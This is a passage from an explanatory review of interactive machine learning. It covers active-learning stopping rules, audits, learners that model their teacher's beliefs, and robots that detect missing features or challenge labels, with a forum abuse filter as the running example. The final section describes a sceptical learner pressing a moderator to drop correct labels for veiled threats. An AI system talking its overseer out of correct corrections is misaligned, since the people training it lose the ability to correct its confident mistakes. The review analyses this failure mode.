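where a is the accuracy at the stopping point, m the cost of a mistake, n the number of predictions the model will make, j the number of labels and l the cost of a label. In their mammogram example, a mistake costs $10,742, a label costs $13.60 and the model reads 336,000 scans. One percentage point of accuracy is then worth about $36 million, or more than 2.6 million labels, which favours rules that stop late. In their advertising example, with 2,000 predictions, $20 mistakes and $1 labels, the same improvement is worth only 400 labels.

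Newer rules monitor other quantities:

- *Efficient Biological Data Acquisition through Inference Set Design* (2024) stops when a bound on accuracy over a fixed set of samples passes a target. In its tests, the true accuracy was above the target at that point. The bound assumes that the model's confidence is at least weakly calibrated, so a large group of confident mistakes could invalidate it.
- *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) measures how smoothly a language model represents the examples it asks about. Smoother representations mean that there is less left to learn from them. The rule did better than the average over all possible stopping points, which is a low bar.
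- *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (2026) estimates the probability of a rare failure and stops when the highest and lowest of its last few estimates are close enough together.

Few projects seem to use these stopping rules. According to *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), studies in that field rarely report one, and most continue until they have spent a fixed budget. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning with language models, notes that traditional rules assume every label costs the same, which isn't true when a language model provides some of them.

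### Why a model stops changing

Ideally, new labels stop changing the model because it has learned the rule. If the filter already sorts messages as the moderator would, new labels only confirm its answers.

The learner may also be requesting labels in the wrong places, as the filter did when it kept requesting them for banter. *DEUCE* (2025) calls this the "missed cluster effect". The slides *active learning* give an example with four groups that make up 45, 5, 5 and 45 percent of the data. A learner that always requests a label for the point nearest its boundary settles on a classifier with 5 percent error, although one with 2.5 percent error is available. Even unlimited labels don't help, because the learner keeps requesting them in the same place. Its predictions would be stable, so a stopping rule based on stability would end the labeling there.

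A larger or more representative stop set doesn't solve this, because the filter can give the neglected messages the same wrong answer every time, even when the stop set includes them. It's more useful to check which parts of the data the labels came from. *Dirichlet Active Learning* (2023) groups the data into clusters and tracks the share of clusters from which the learner has requested at least one label. This takes no extra labelling, but it can reveal a neglected group only if the clustering has separated that group from the rest.

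Another possibility is that the hypothesis space can't express the correction, as with the toy filter and "nobody would miss you if you left". More labels then only reinforce a compromise among the examples. One older stopping rule, based on the assumption that the learner can't account for every example, stops when the model's confidence keeps falling. But falling confidence is a poor sign of this fault. When Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker tested the rule, it stopped after 181 labels on the newsgroup posts, with an F1 score of 18, but went through all 56,000 messages on the TREC spam data.

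Finally, the labels may cancel out. Suppose the moderator has labelled 40 messages containing "clown", half of them as abusive. If the filter estimates the probability of abuse from these proportions, another "abusive" label moves it only from 50 to 51 percent, so the filter has reached a plateau as measured by probabilities. But the flip rate may still be high, because every "clown" message in the reference set can change class at once each time the estimate crosses 50 percent. It's therefore worth tracking both the probabilities and the flip rate.

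### What a random audit can find

Suppose a filter has a reference set of 1,000 messages and marks 200 of them as abusive. Each new batch of labels changes three of its answers. Kappa is about 0.99, just above the threshold, so the rule based on stable predictions ends the training. But 100 of the messages are veiled threats, a type the filter has never requested labels for and passes as acceptable. Even if all its other answers are right, the filter is only 90 percent accurate and misses a third of the abuse.

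An audit, like the random check that Angluin suggested, can reveal this. The moderator should label the messages without seeing the filter's answers. If a cluster makes up a share p of all cases, n random messages include at least one of its members with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95 percent chance, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The times in the table assume 17.3 labels a minute, the rate at which people answered the robot's questions in the car-price experiment:

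| Share of cases in the cluster | Random messages needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | under 2 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | about 17 minutes |
| 0.05% | about 6,000 | almost 6 hours |

Each missing group in the 50,000-message archive is the size shown in the bottom row, and auditing is hopeless at that size. It works very well for the 10 percent cluster, where an audit of 29 messages would include about three threats on average, though the moderator would still have to notice that these mistakes have something in common.

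The audit has to be separate from the learner's queries, because Levonian and colleagues found that those give a biased estimate of performance.

Alternatively, the moderator could read a dozen rules that summarise the filter. A broad rule such as "no insult, so acceptable" would probably cover the threats along with hundreds of harmless messages, and the moderator would have to think of the exception. Whether they do depends more on their experience than on how common the threats are.

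The moderator would have to read each rule in about 8 seconds to take no longer than the audit for a 10 percent cluster, or in almost a minute and a half for a 1 percent cluster. But the audits have a 95 percent chance of finding the cluster, and a moderator reading rules may do much worse. If the moderator has an even chance of thinking of the exception, reading the rules is as good as auditing 7 messages in the 10 percent case or 69 in the 1 percent case. The tests with simulated teachers didn't measure how long a moderator takes to read the rules or how likely the moderator is to think of the exception.

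So an audit is better for common mistakes, and it is the only one of the two methods that estimates the error rate. Reading the rules is more useful for rare mistakes that the teacher would recognise.

### A loop that combines the steps

The low-impact trigger can start both checks. One possible version of the loop is:

```
choose a large random reference set R, without labels
fit the model to the starting labels

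QUERY
    get labels for a batch of uncertain cases
    refit the model

MEASURE
    k = average kappa on R over the last three refits
    if k is below 0.99, and the interval has not run out,
    and the teacher has not asked to look:
        go to QUERY

AUDIT
    get the teacher's labels for n new random cases
    count the model's mistakes

REQUEST INSPECTION
    show a summary of the model, with the cases under each rule
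    ask for counterexamples

RESUME OR STOP
    if k is at least 0.99, the audit is within tolerance,
    and the teacher found no counterexample:
        stop
    if the same mistakes have survived a refit:
        check the features and the labels
    otherwise:
        add the new labels and counterexamples, refit, go to QUERY
```

The audit comes before the inspection so that the teacher labels the random cases without having seen the model's rules. Each audit needs new cases because the old ones become training data. Repeated audits also give a faulty model more chances to pass. If the 10 percent cluster went uncorrected through ten audits of 29 messages each, and one mistake failed an audit, the filter would have a 38 percent chance of passing at least one. Later audits should therefore be larger.

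The evidence for these steps is uneven. Researchers have tested label queries extensively, with both people and simulations. They have tested kappa on many data sets as a signal to stop, but not as a signal to show the teacher a summary, though Bloodgood and Grothendieck note that knowing when to switch strategies is a similar problem. The audit sizes follow from probability theory and assume that the teacher labels correctly. The request to inspect has been tested only with simulated teachers who received a summary in every round, so those tests don't show whether an occasional summary is enough. Lin and colleagues' results support returning to label queries after a search, but their system based its decisions on cost and ran no audits. The complete loop, including the order of its steps and its thresholds, remains untested.

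## How can the machine tell that its teacher misjudges what it knows?

A machine can only infer what its teacher believes, by comparing the teacher's choices with those that would make sense given what the machine has learned. A teacher who repeats examples the machine already knows may be underestimating its knowledge, and one who tries to finish early may be overestimating it. In the main experiment, a machine that looked for such signs and responded to them got more informative examples from people. It did not clearly shorten the lessons, and people were no more confident about what it had learned. Teachers may also do these things for other reasons, so the signs justify a short message to the teacher but not a change in how the machine interprets the teacher's examples.

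### Four signs in the teacher's behaviour

Suppose a moderator has given the forum filter five veiled threats, all about where someone lives. The filter now catches threats that mention addresses, but not ones about jobs or families. The moderator sees it catch another threat that mentions an address, concludes that it can recognize threats, and stops. A second moderator, who never looks at the filter's output, volunteers a twentieth plain insult, although the filter has sorted insults correctly since the third. The first moderator overestimates the filter and the second underestimates it, but both moderators' latest labels change almost nothing, so the flip rate can't be used to distinguish the two errors.

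The machine has to look at what each teacher does:

| What the teacher does | What the machine can check | What the teacher may believe | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives redundant examples | The label eliminates no rules | The machine hasn't learned this yet | The case is common and worth reinforcing |
| Tries to finish early | Several rules still fit the labels | The machine knows the rule | The teacher has run out of time |
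| Neglects alternatives | No example separates the likeliest rule from its rivals | The machine has already ruled them out | The teacher knows of no such example |
| Keeps testing known cases | All remaining rules agree on the answer | The machine is still unreliable here | The teacher is checking that an update broke nothing |

Early finishing was common in the car-price experiment. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, a review of 20 robot-teaching papers, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) found examples of both kinds of misjudgement. In one study, people who gave all their demonstrations before the robot learned anything repeated themselves and took longer than people whose robot learned as they went and asked for demonstrations. In three other studies, scripted movements, gaze or prompt responses made a robot appear to be learning when it wasn't, and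 people adjusted their demonstrations to suit it.

The machine's own questions can also mislead its teacher. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) describes a robot that asks about one pile of cards while its teacher is working on another. The question may be the most informative one available, but the teacher may conclude that the robot hasn't followed the lesson and repeat it.

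### A card game with 24 rules

Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, built a learner that tries to detect when its teacher misjudges what it knows. The teacher sorts cards into two bins. Every card has a colour, a fill, a number and a shape, each with three values. A rule uses one of these features, assigns one value to bin 1 and another to bin 2, and allows the remaining value in either. For example, red cards might go in bin 1, blue in bin 2, and green in either. There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 such rules.

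In each round, the teacher places a card and the learner makes a statement about the rule. The teacher tries to end the session when they think the learner is certain of the rule. If the learner isn't certain, the session continues, so a failed attempt shows that the teacher overestimated what the learner knew.

The value that can go in either bin makes the rule harder to teach than it looks. A card in bin 1 eliminates every rule that reserves one of its values for bin 2, and vice versa. No matter how many red cards the teacher puts in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2, three colour rules survive:

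- red in bin 1, blue in bin 2
- red in bin 1, green in bin 2
- green in bin 1, blue in bin 2

To eliminate the two wrong ones, the teacher has to put a green card in each bin. Four well-chosen cards are enough to teach the whole rule. Three go in bin 1, and together they show every fill, number and shape and include a red card and a green card but no blue ones. The fourth is a green card in bin 2.

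But a green card seems a poor way to illustrate a rule about red and blue. People who rely on the representativeness heuristic judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles what they have in mind, so Callaghan and colleagues expect such teachers to keep playing red and blue cards and neglect the cards that would eliminate other rules. They also model confirmation bias, which leads people to look for evidence that fits their existing beliefs. A teacher with this bias expects the learner to talk about red and blue and is less prepared for a statement about diamonds.

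### From the teacher's cards to the teacher's beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe from what they do. Second-order theory of mind also covers their beliefs about someone else's beliefs. Here, the learner estimates what the teacher thinks the learner believes. In this system, a belief is a probability, and the learner keeps one for each rule and one for each of several models of the teacher.

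Callaghan and colleagues take this structure from the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP), a framework for planning around agents that have beliefs of their own. They use it only to keep track of beliefs and leave out the planning, which takes the most computation. After each card, the learner does the following:

1. It works out which card each model of the teacher would have predicted.
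2. It raises the probability of the models whose predictions match the card.
3. It updates what the teacher would now think the learner believes, according to each model.
4. It compares that with its actual beliefs.

The teacher models differ in a parameter, β, which sets how strongly the resemblance between a card and a rule distorts the teacher's reasoning. The same mathematical distortion represents both the representativeness heuristic, where it changes what the teacher thinks the learner will infer from a card, and confirmation bias, where it changes what the teacher infers from the learner's statements.

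Suppose p is the probability that the learner actually gives to part of the rule, such as "the feature is shape". According to teacher model m, the teacher thinks the learner gives it probability qₘ. The discrepancy is the distance between the two, |p − qₘ|. If wₘ is the probability of the model, a slightly simplified version of the learner's score is

p · Σ wₘ · qₘ · |p − qₘ|

Suppose the learner is undecided between shape and fill, so p is 0.5. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to a biased teacher who thinks the learner is 95 percent sure of shape, and 0.2 to an unbiased teacher who judges the learner correctly. The score is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.45, or about 0.17. The highest possible score is 0.25, which occurs when the learner is undecided and the teacher is sure that the learner is certain. With a single teacher model, swapping p and q gives the same score, so the score alone can't distinguish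 an overestimate from an underestimate.

When the score is below a threshold that the researchers chose by experiment, the learner makes a single confidence statement beginning with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if". The statement is about a part of the rule that the learner would benefit a lot from settling. Above the threshold, the learner adds an understanding statement, which names what the teacher seems to want it to know and an alternative that is still possible.

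In one simulation, a biased teacher taught the rule that diamonds go in bin 1 and ovals in bin 2, while squiggles can go in either. In round 5, the second-order learner responded, "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape", and added that it could still be colour. An ordinary learner said only that it thought the feature was shape, which could encourage a teacher to stop. By round 23, the second-order learner had moved on to the values, saying that the teacher seemed to want it to know that diamonds belonged in bin 1, but that it could still be squiggles. This tells the teacher what is missing, since a squiggle in bin 2 would eliminate that alternative. However, both learners' sessions were still going in round 31, so the example doesn't show that these statements help.

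### What happened with human teachers

Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people and analysed results from 30, after excluding three who misunderstood the task and two whose software failed. Each participant taught three learners. The second-order learner made understanding statements as described above. A matched learner made two confidence statements whenever the second-order model would have added an understanding statement, and a random learner made two at random times. Participants could earn an extra dollar by ending a session exactly when the learner had learned the rule.

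The main measure was relative information gain, the information in the card that the teacher played divided by the information in the best card available. If the three shape rules are left, another diamond in bin 1 scores 0 and a squiggle in either bin scores 1. The F values below have 2 and 58 degrees of freedom:

| Measure | Overall test | Difference between learners |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the next card after one statement (timing) | F = 7.163, p < 0.002 | Second-order and matched better than random |
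| Information in the next card after two statements (content) | F = 7.888, p < 0.0009 | Second-order better than both others |
| Cards played before the session ended successfully | F = 2.614, p < 0.082 | Second-order needed fewer than matched |
| Early attempts to finish | F = 2.394, p < 0.100 | None at the usual threshold |
| Cards played after the learner knew the rule | Not significant | None |
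| Time per card and per session | Not significant | None |
| Confidence in the learner or the teaching | Not significant | None |
| Rated usefulness of the feedback | p < 0.0009 | 3.62 for second-order, 3.14 for each of the others |

The test of content gives the best evidence. The second-order and matched learners made two statements under the same conditions, so the difference between them probably comes from what they told the teacher.

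The timing result is harder to interpret because it covers only cards that followed a single statement. With the second-order and matched learners, these cards came from rounds in which the model had detected no problem, so the teacher was probably already playing well. The random learner made single statements in both good and bad rounds, so its teachers could look worse even if the timing had no effect.

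The measures closest to the teacher's beliefs hardly changed. The second-order learner did not reduce the number of cards teachers played after it knew the rule, which is a direct count of unnecessary teaching. The drop in early attempts to finish could easily be chance. The difference in session length is also weak evidence, because the overall test across the three learners missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that the game was simple enough for people to find an adequate strategy with any of the learners. Many participants said they couldn't tell the learners apart or found them equally easy to teach.

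### How people read a learner

The two biases explain only some of what people conclude from watching a machine learn. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people videos of simulated robots that learned by trial and error. One robot cleaned a room and the other pushed a box of medicine across a table. People's estimates of progress rose as the robots improved, and on average they correctly recognised which robot was ahead early on and which was ahead later. But they often explained the learning in human terms, describing robots that remembered mistakes, reasoned about furniture and planned routes. In other answers, people said that no learning was taking place.

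*Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) reanalysed these answers and found that people often mistook exploration for aimlessness and seemed to equate learning with visible success. This kind of robot can learn a good deal before its behaviour changes. It keeps an estimate of the future reward for each move. Suppose it reaches the exit for the first time and receives a reward of 1 when it expected 0. With the learning rate of 0.1 used in the paper's simulation, it raises its estimate for the last move by 0.1. On the next visit, the estimate for the move before that rises by less than 0.01. The robot may need many more visits before it heads straight for the exit and an observer can see that it has learned something.

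To make this progress visible, Hilpert and colleagues propose a signal based on the average size of the robot's recent prediction errors. Over the last five steps of that first successful visit, the average would be 0.2 if one error had size 1 and the other four were zero. In simulations, the signal peaked at rewards and faded as the robot mastered the task, but Hilpert and colleagues have not yet tested whether it helps people.

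People also judge a learner against its own past. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Each person saw the dog make two bad, mediocre or perfect trips. On its third trip, every dog took the mediocre route, which was safe but longer than necessary. Participants rated each step from −50, for punishment, to 50, for reward. These are their ratings of the first step of that trip:

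| The dog's first two trips | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Mediocre | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Perfect | −10.8 | −18 |

So the same step tended to earn praise from people who had seen a bad dog and blame from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback as the advantage of an action a in situation s:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is Q − V, where Q is the value of taking the action and then continuing as usual, and V is the value of the learner's usual behaviour. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle one has an advantage of about +1 if the learner usually takes the worst action, and about −1 if it usually takes the best. As a good action becomes a habit, its advantage falls to zero, so the praise should stop.

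If a moderator keeps praising the filter for catching plain insults, they may think insults are still hard for it to catch. When the praise stops, the moderator may consider the lesson learned, but they may also be tired, since MacGlashan and colleagues point out that trainers give less feedback as they tire. A learner that treats the lack of praise as a sign that the action was wrong could unlearn what it had just learned.

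### Asking the teacher, or telling them anyway

Instead of inferring the teacher's intentions from a few choices, the machine can ask about them. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, had 150 people teach a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a puzzle similar to sudoku. In each round, the teacher showed it three tokens and described the intended lesson in up to ten words. A language model matched the description to a list of concepts, and the system calculated

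mismatch = 1 − (intended concepts learned / all concepts learned)

People who received feedback based on this score taught the robot 81 percent of the concepts on average, compared with 73 percent for people who were told only whether the robot had learned something and 68 percent for people who received no such feedback. The difference between 81 and 73 percent was barely significant in a one-sided test. People who received the mismatch feedback rated their own understanding of the robot no higher than the others did.

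If a teacher intends to teach "unique shapes" and "unique colours" but the robot learns only about colours, the published formula gives a mismatch of 1 − 1/1 = 0, so the system would miss the teacher's mistaken belief that both lessons succeeded. Richter and colleagues give 0.5 for this case in their example, which would be correct if they divided by the number of intended concepts.

Sometimes the machine already knows why a teacher's picture of it is out of date. When two moderators train the same filter, each misses what the other has taught. Mirenzi and Admoni call this gap drift and measure it in bits. For rules that can be counted, it is

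drift = log₂(rules the teacher thinks are left / rules actually left)

Suppose a second moderator labels "you are an idiot" for the toy filter, which reduces its eight checklists to four. The first moderator still thinks there are eight, so the drift is 1 bit. If the first moderator now offers another message with the same features, they will expect it to eliminate half the checklists, but it will eliminate none. The filter could prevent this by telling them that abuse doesn't have to be in capitals. It needs only a record of which examples each moderator has seen, not a theory of the moderator's biases.

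Mirenzi and Admoni tested such statements in sessions with human teachers, who took turns with a simulated co-teacher whose examples they couldn't see. The robot either opened each of their rounds with a statement chosen to correct what they presumably believed about it, gave a plain summary of its own beliefs, or gave no statement. The targeted statements brought the robot's final preferences slightly closer to the correct ones, by 0.30 standard deviations compared with no statement and 0.24 compared with the summary. But those results include the co-teacher's contribution. When Mirenzi and Admoni counted only the improvement from people's own rounds, the targeted statements still beat no statement by 0.24, but their 0.07 advantage over the summary was not significant. A plain summary may therefore provide much of the benefit without any model of the teacher.

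### When good teaching looks like a bias

Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, show how many different intentions can lie behind a teacher's behaviour. They asked the 34 people who watched the robot videos how they would help the robot in each one, and organised the 204 answers into a framework called TOSS:

- Triggers are the behaviours that prompt a teacher to act, such as a repeated failure or an improvement on earlier attempts.
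- Objectives are what the teacher wants to change: how the robot moves, what it achieves or what it knows.
- Signals are ways of communicating, such as praise, correction, demonstration, information or deliberate silence.
- Strategies are overall approaches, such as coaching the robot, redesigning it, simplifying its task or leaving it alone.

A teacher who does nothing may be testing the robot, letting it explore, or satisfied that it has mastered the task. Some people also said they would step in before anything went wrong, so the robot can't assume that an intervention means the teacher has seen a mistake. These answers describe what people thought they would do, since none of them taught a robot. The same people took part in the study of observers, so the two sets of findings don't independently support each other.

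The second-order learner seems to have misread good teaching in another simulation of the diamonds-and-ovals rule, where the teacher had no bias. In round 5, it told the teacher that they seemed to want it to know that squiggles belonged in bin 1. A careful teacher would play a squiggle in bin 1 to show that squiggles aren't reserved for bin 2, so the learner may have mistaken a useful card for the teacher's goal. By the end of the session, it gave a probability of 0.9 to the correct model of the teacher.

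Such mistakes are likely to be more common outside the card game. In the game, the learner could consider all 24 rules and predict what a teacher with either of two biases would play. The forum filter can't list every rule that fits its labels, and it has no good way to predict which message a moderator will remember next. A moderator who volunteers only insults may have a narrow idea of abuse, or insults may have been the only abuse on the forum that week. Callaghan and colleagues acknowledge that tracking nested beliefs takes too much computation for more complex tasks.

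Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied a related problem, in which a robot doesn't know whether a person is choosing actions to teach it or simply acting. They proved that taking the actions literally is more robust to a wrong assumption about the person. A cautious filter could likewise accept the moderator's labels as they are and use its guess about the moderator's beliefs only to decide when to send a message. If the guess is wrong, the moderator reads one unnecessary sentence. If the filter instead gave less weight to examples from a moderator it considered biased, a wrong guess could make it ignore correct labels.

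## How can the machine tell that the fault lies in its own model or in the labels?

A label may conflict with everything the machine has learned because the machine can't represent what the teacher means, because the teacher made a slip, or because the teacher's idea of the target has changed. All three look like noise to the machine, but it can usually tell them apart by asking a few old questions again. In experiments, robots that learned less from corrections they couldn't explain made fewer unwanted changes to their behaviour. A phone app that challenged its users' labels learned no better on average than one that never did, mainly because the users stood by most of their answers.

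Suppose the forum filter has learned that "clown" is abusive, and the moderator labels "you absolute clown" acceptable. The sender and recipient may be old friends, which the filter can't detect because its only input is the text. It would then need a new feature, such as how often two members talk. If the moderator clicked the wrong button, only that label needs correcting. But if the moderator decided last week to allow mild insults, dozens of older labels are out of date.

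### When even the best rule makes the teacher look erratic

A hypothesis space is misspecified when none of its rules comes close to what the teacher wants. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies this with a robot arm that carries a cup and learns when people push it off its path. The robot scores movements by features such as the cup's height above the table and its distance from a laptop. Each hypothesis, θ, is a set of weights for these features.

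The robot assumes noisy rational choice, which means that people tend to choose good movements but don't always choose the best one. The probability that someone chooses movement x is

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β · C_θ(x)) / Σ exp(−β · C_θ(x′))

where C_θ(x) is the cost of the movement under θ, and the sum covers every movement the person could have chosen. β is the person's consistency. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they always choose the movement with the lowest cost.

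Designers usually fix β in advance, which forces the robot to attribute every push to one of its hypotheses. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β as well. If β is low under every hypothesis, the person looks erratic under all of them, so the person probably wants something the robot can't represent.

Suppose the robot has two equally likely hypotheses, that the person cares about staying close to the table or about avoiding the laptop. The person can make one of three corrections:

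| Correction | Cost if the table matters | Cost if the laptop matters |
|---|---|---|
| Push the cup down | 0 | 2 |
| Push it sideways | 2 | 0 |
| Twist it upright | 1 | 2 |

Someone who twists the cup wants it upright, but the robot has no feature for that. The twist also lowers the cup slightly, so it fits the table hypothesis a little better. With β fixed at 2, a twist has a probability of 0.117 if the table matters and 0.018 if the laptop does, and the robot becomes 87 percent sure that the table matters. If the robot instead starts by considering β = 0 and β = 2 equally likely, it can also explain the twist as a random choice, with a probability of one third under either hypothesis. The table shows how sure the robot becomes that the table matters:

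| Correction | β fixed, after one | β fixed, after three | β estimated, after one | β estimated, after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push down | 98% | over 99% | 77% | 95% |
| Twist upright | 87% | over 99% | 56% | 51% |

Estimating β slows the robot down when it does understand the correction, but repeated twists no longer convince it that the table matters.

The full calculation takes too long while the arm is moving, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. The robot compares the person's push, u, with the smallest push, u\*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

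β̂ = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is how much the person is assumed to mind the effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push almost straight down, which makes the difference small and β̂ high. Someone who pushes mostly sideways and lowers the cup by accident seems to have wasted effort. If that makes the difference eight times as large, β̂ is an eighth as high. The robot then scales its usual update by the probability that its features explain the push. The researchers calibrated this probability with earlier pushes whose purpose they knew.

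Twelve people tested the method by correcting the cup's height or angle, with a robot that either had the relevant feature or lacked it. When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β brought its behaviour significantly closer to the intended behaviour than fixing β did. When it had the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants reported fewer unwanted changes, but they didn't rate the robot as better at the task or at understanding them. That makes sense, because a robot that ignores a correction still hasn't done what the person wanted.

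Tests with full demonstrations revealed two kinds of misdiagnosis. In one test, people showed the robot how to keep the cup away from their bodies, a feature it didn't have. From one starting point, it correctly found that no hypothesis fitted. From another, some of the demonstrations also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded from these that the laptop was what mattered. In another test, the robot did know about the relevant feature, the cup's height, but a single demonstration could still look erratic because its formula favoured dropping the cup to table level immediately, while people lowered it gradually. A low β can therefore also mean that the robot has the wrong model of how people behave, and Bobu and colleagues' method can't distinguish this from a missing feature.

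A larger hypothesis space makes a missing feature harder to detect, because some rule will fit almost any single correction. The forum filter could fit the friends' banter with a rule based on the word "absolute". It would need many more exceptions, in different words, before every such rule failed.

### Asking for the missing feature

Learning less from a correction it can't explain limits the damage but doesn't teach the robot the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot therefore responds to a low β by asking for feature traces, which are movements from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach it about the laptop, a person might start with the arm directly above the laptop and move it away until the distance feels comfortable.

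The robot assumes that the feature weakens along the trace, so each pair of positions provides a comparison and the person doesn't have to assign a number to any position. Traces in the experiments had 39 positions on average, and a trace of that length gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons. The robot then uses the new feature to learn from the push it couldn't explain.

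The alternative is to ask for complete demonstrations and have a network learn the features and their weights together. Bobu and colleagues found that preferences learned from an expert's feature traces were more accurate than those learned from the expert's demonstrations, regardless of how much data they used. Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. Preferences learned from their traces were still more accurate than those learned from the expert's demonstrations.

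But the participants all had a technical background and were told which feature to teach, whereas a moderator would first have to realise that the filter doesn't take friendships into account. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to robots that start with no features. The extended method outperformed learning from demonstrations most of the time, though the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

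Sometimes the robot has the right feature but its teacher has neglected it. A person whose demonstrations pass the laptop at very different distances may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for a feature that varies more across demonstrations than it would if the person were controlling it. The robot then names the feature, for example by saying it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations.

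In a study with 12 people, the robot's preferences improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it named the neglected feature. They got worse by 0.018 when it gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed people its current behaviour. Most of the advantage came from the robot treating the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about the feature it had named. When Merker and colleagues weighted the demonstrations the same way in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature, so the study doesn't show how well it can identify the neglected feature with human teachers.

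Teachers can also describe the missing feature in words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which passes a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" to a language model along with a list of the robot's features. The process has three steps:

1. The language model judges whether the existing features account for the correction. If not, it names a new one and writes the code to measure it.
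2. It broadens features that are too narrow, for example from laptops to all electronic devices.
3. It removes features that don't matter for the task, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

In seven simulated navigation tasks, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. Twelve people who typed corrections for a simulated arm rated FLEX significantly higher than two simpler methods at understanding their intentions.

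All the experiments used GPT-4o, now an old model, and FLEX relies on the model's common sense, which works less well for unusual personal preferences. FLEX also assumes that every correction is about which features matter. If someone says "stay even further away from the laptop", which is a request to give an existing feature more weight, FLEX ignores it. It has no step for checking whether the teacher is wrong, so it could respond to a careless correction by adding a feature that nobody wanted.

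### Challenging a label

Sceptical learning, introduced by Zeni and colleagues in 2019, makes the opposite assumption, that the machine can represent the target and the teacher may have given a wrong label. When a label conflicts with the machine's prediction, the machine compares its confidence in the prediction with its estimate of the teacher's reliability, which is based on how many of the teacher's mistakes it has caught before. If the prediction seems more reliable, the machine asks the teacher to reconsider the label.

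The original version used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. *Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2020) points out that random forests can be very confident about cases unlike any they have seen. Such a learner may fail to ask about new kinds of cases, and it may keep challenging a teacher who has always been right.

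They replaced the forests with Gaussian processes, which become less certain the further a case is from the training examples. If the teacher's label differs from the machine's, the machine challenges it with probability

γ = Φ(δ / σ)

where δ is the difference between the machine's scores for the two labels, σ is its uncertainty, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With δ = 0.6, the probability is 98 percent when σ is 0.3 and 69 percent when σ is 1.2. The machine always predicts the label with the highest score, so δ can't be negative when the teacher picks a class it already knows. This means that γ never falls below 50 percent. Even where the machine knows almost nothing, it challenges at least half of the labels it disagrees with.

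Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues (2025), in *Help the machine to help you*, tried this version with students at the University of Trento. Every 30 minutes, a phone app asked the students where they were, and it learned to predict their location from sensor data. For the first week, the app accepted every label. For the next two weeks, it sent its challenges together at 7 p.m. each day. In the fourth week, the students checked its predictions. Of the 77 students who installed the app, 58 supplied sensor data and answers.

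On most days, more than half of the challenges went unanswered. For every 100 that students did answer, the results were roughly:

- 25 times, they accepted the machine's label.
- 60 times, they repeated their original label.
- 15 times, they gave a third label.

The learner was about as accurate as a version that never challenged anyone. Bontempelli and colleagues suggest that the students were mostly consistent because the study was short and its questions were only about location. Missing sensor data also made the predictions worse. Zeni and colleagues' earlier work suggests that challenges help most with inattentive teachers and do little for reliable ones.

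The 25 percent figure measures how often students accepted the machine's label, not how often the label was correct. A student asked in the evening about a morning location may trust the phone. But Bontempelli and colleagues note that some students may have rejected the machine's suggestions out of frustration.

### How a machine can talk its teacher out of a correct label

Suppose the filter and the moderator disagree about whether a message is abusive, so one of them must be wrong. If the moderator's error rate is t, the filter's is m, and their errors are independent, the chance that the moderator is wrong is

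t(1 − m) / (t(1 − m) + m(1 − t))

Without being asked, the moderator labels "I know which bus you take home" as abusive, but the filter gives the message a 98 percent chance of being acceptable. If the filter sets m, its own chance of error, to 0.02 and t, the moderator's, to 0.035 (the rate of wrong labels in the car-price experiment), it calculates a 64 percent chance that the moderator is wrong. But the filter gets every veiled threat wrong, so m is actually 1 for these messages and the chance that the moderator is wrong is zero.

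The labels the filter would challenge are the ones that could correct its confident mistakes. If the moderator gave in to one challenge in ten, the filter would lose a tenth of those corrections. Sceptical learning accepts the teacher's reply to a challenge without a further check, so the filter would train on the wrong labels.

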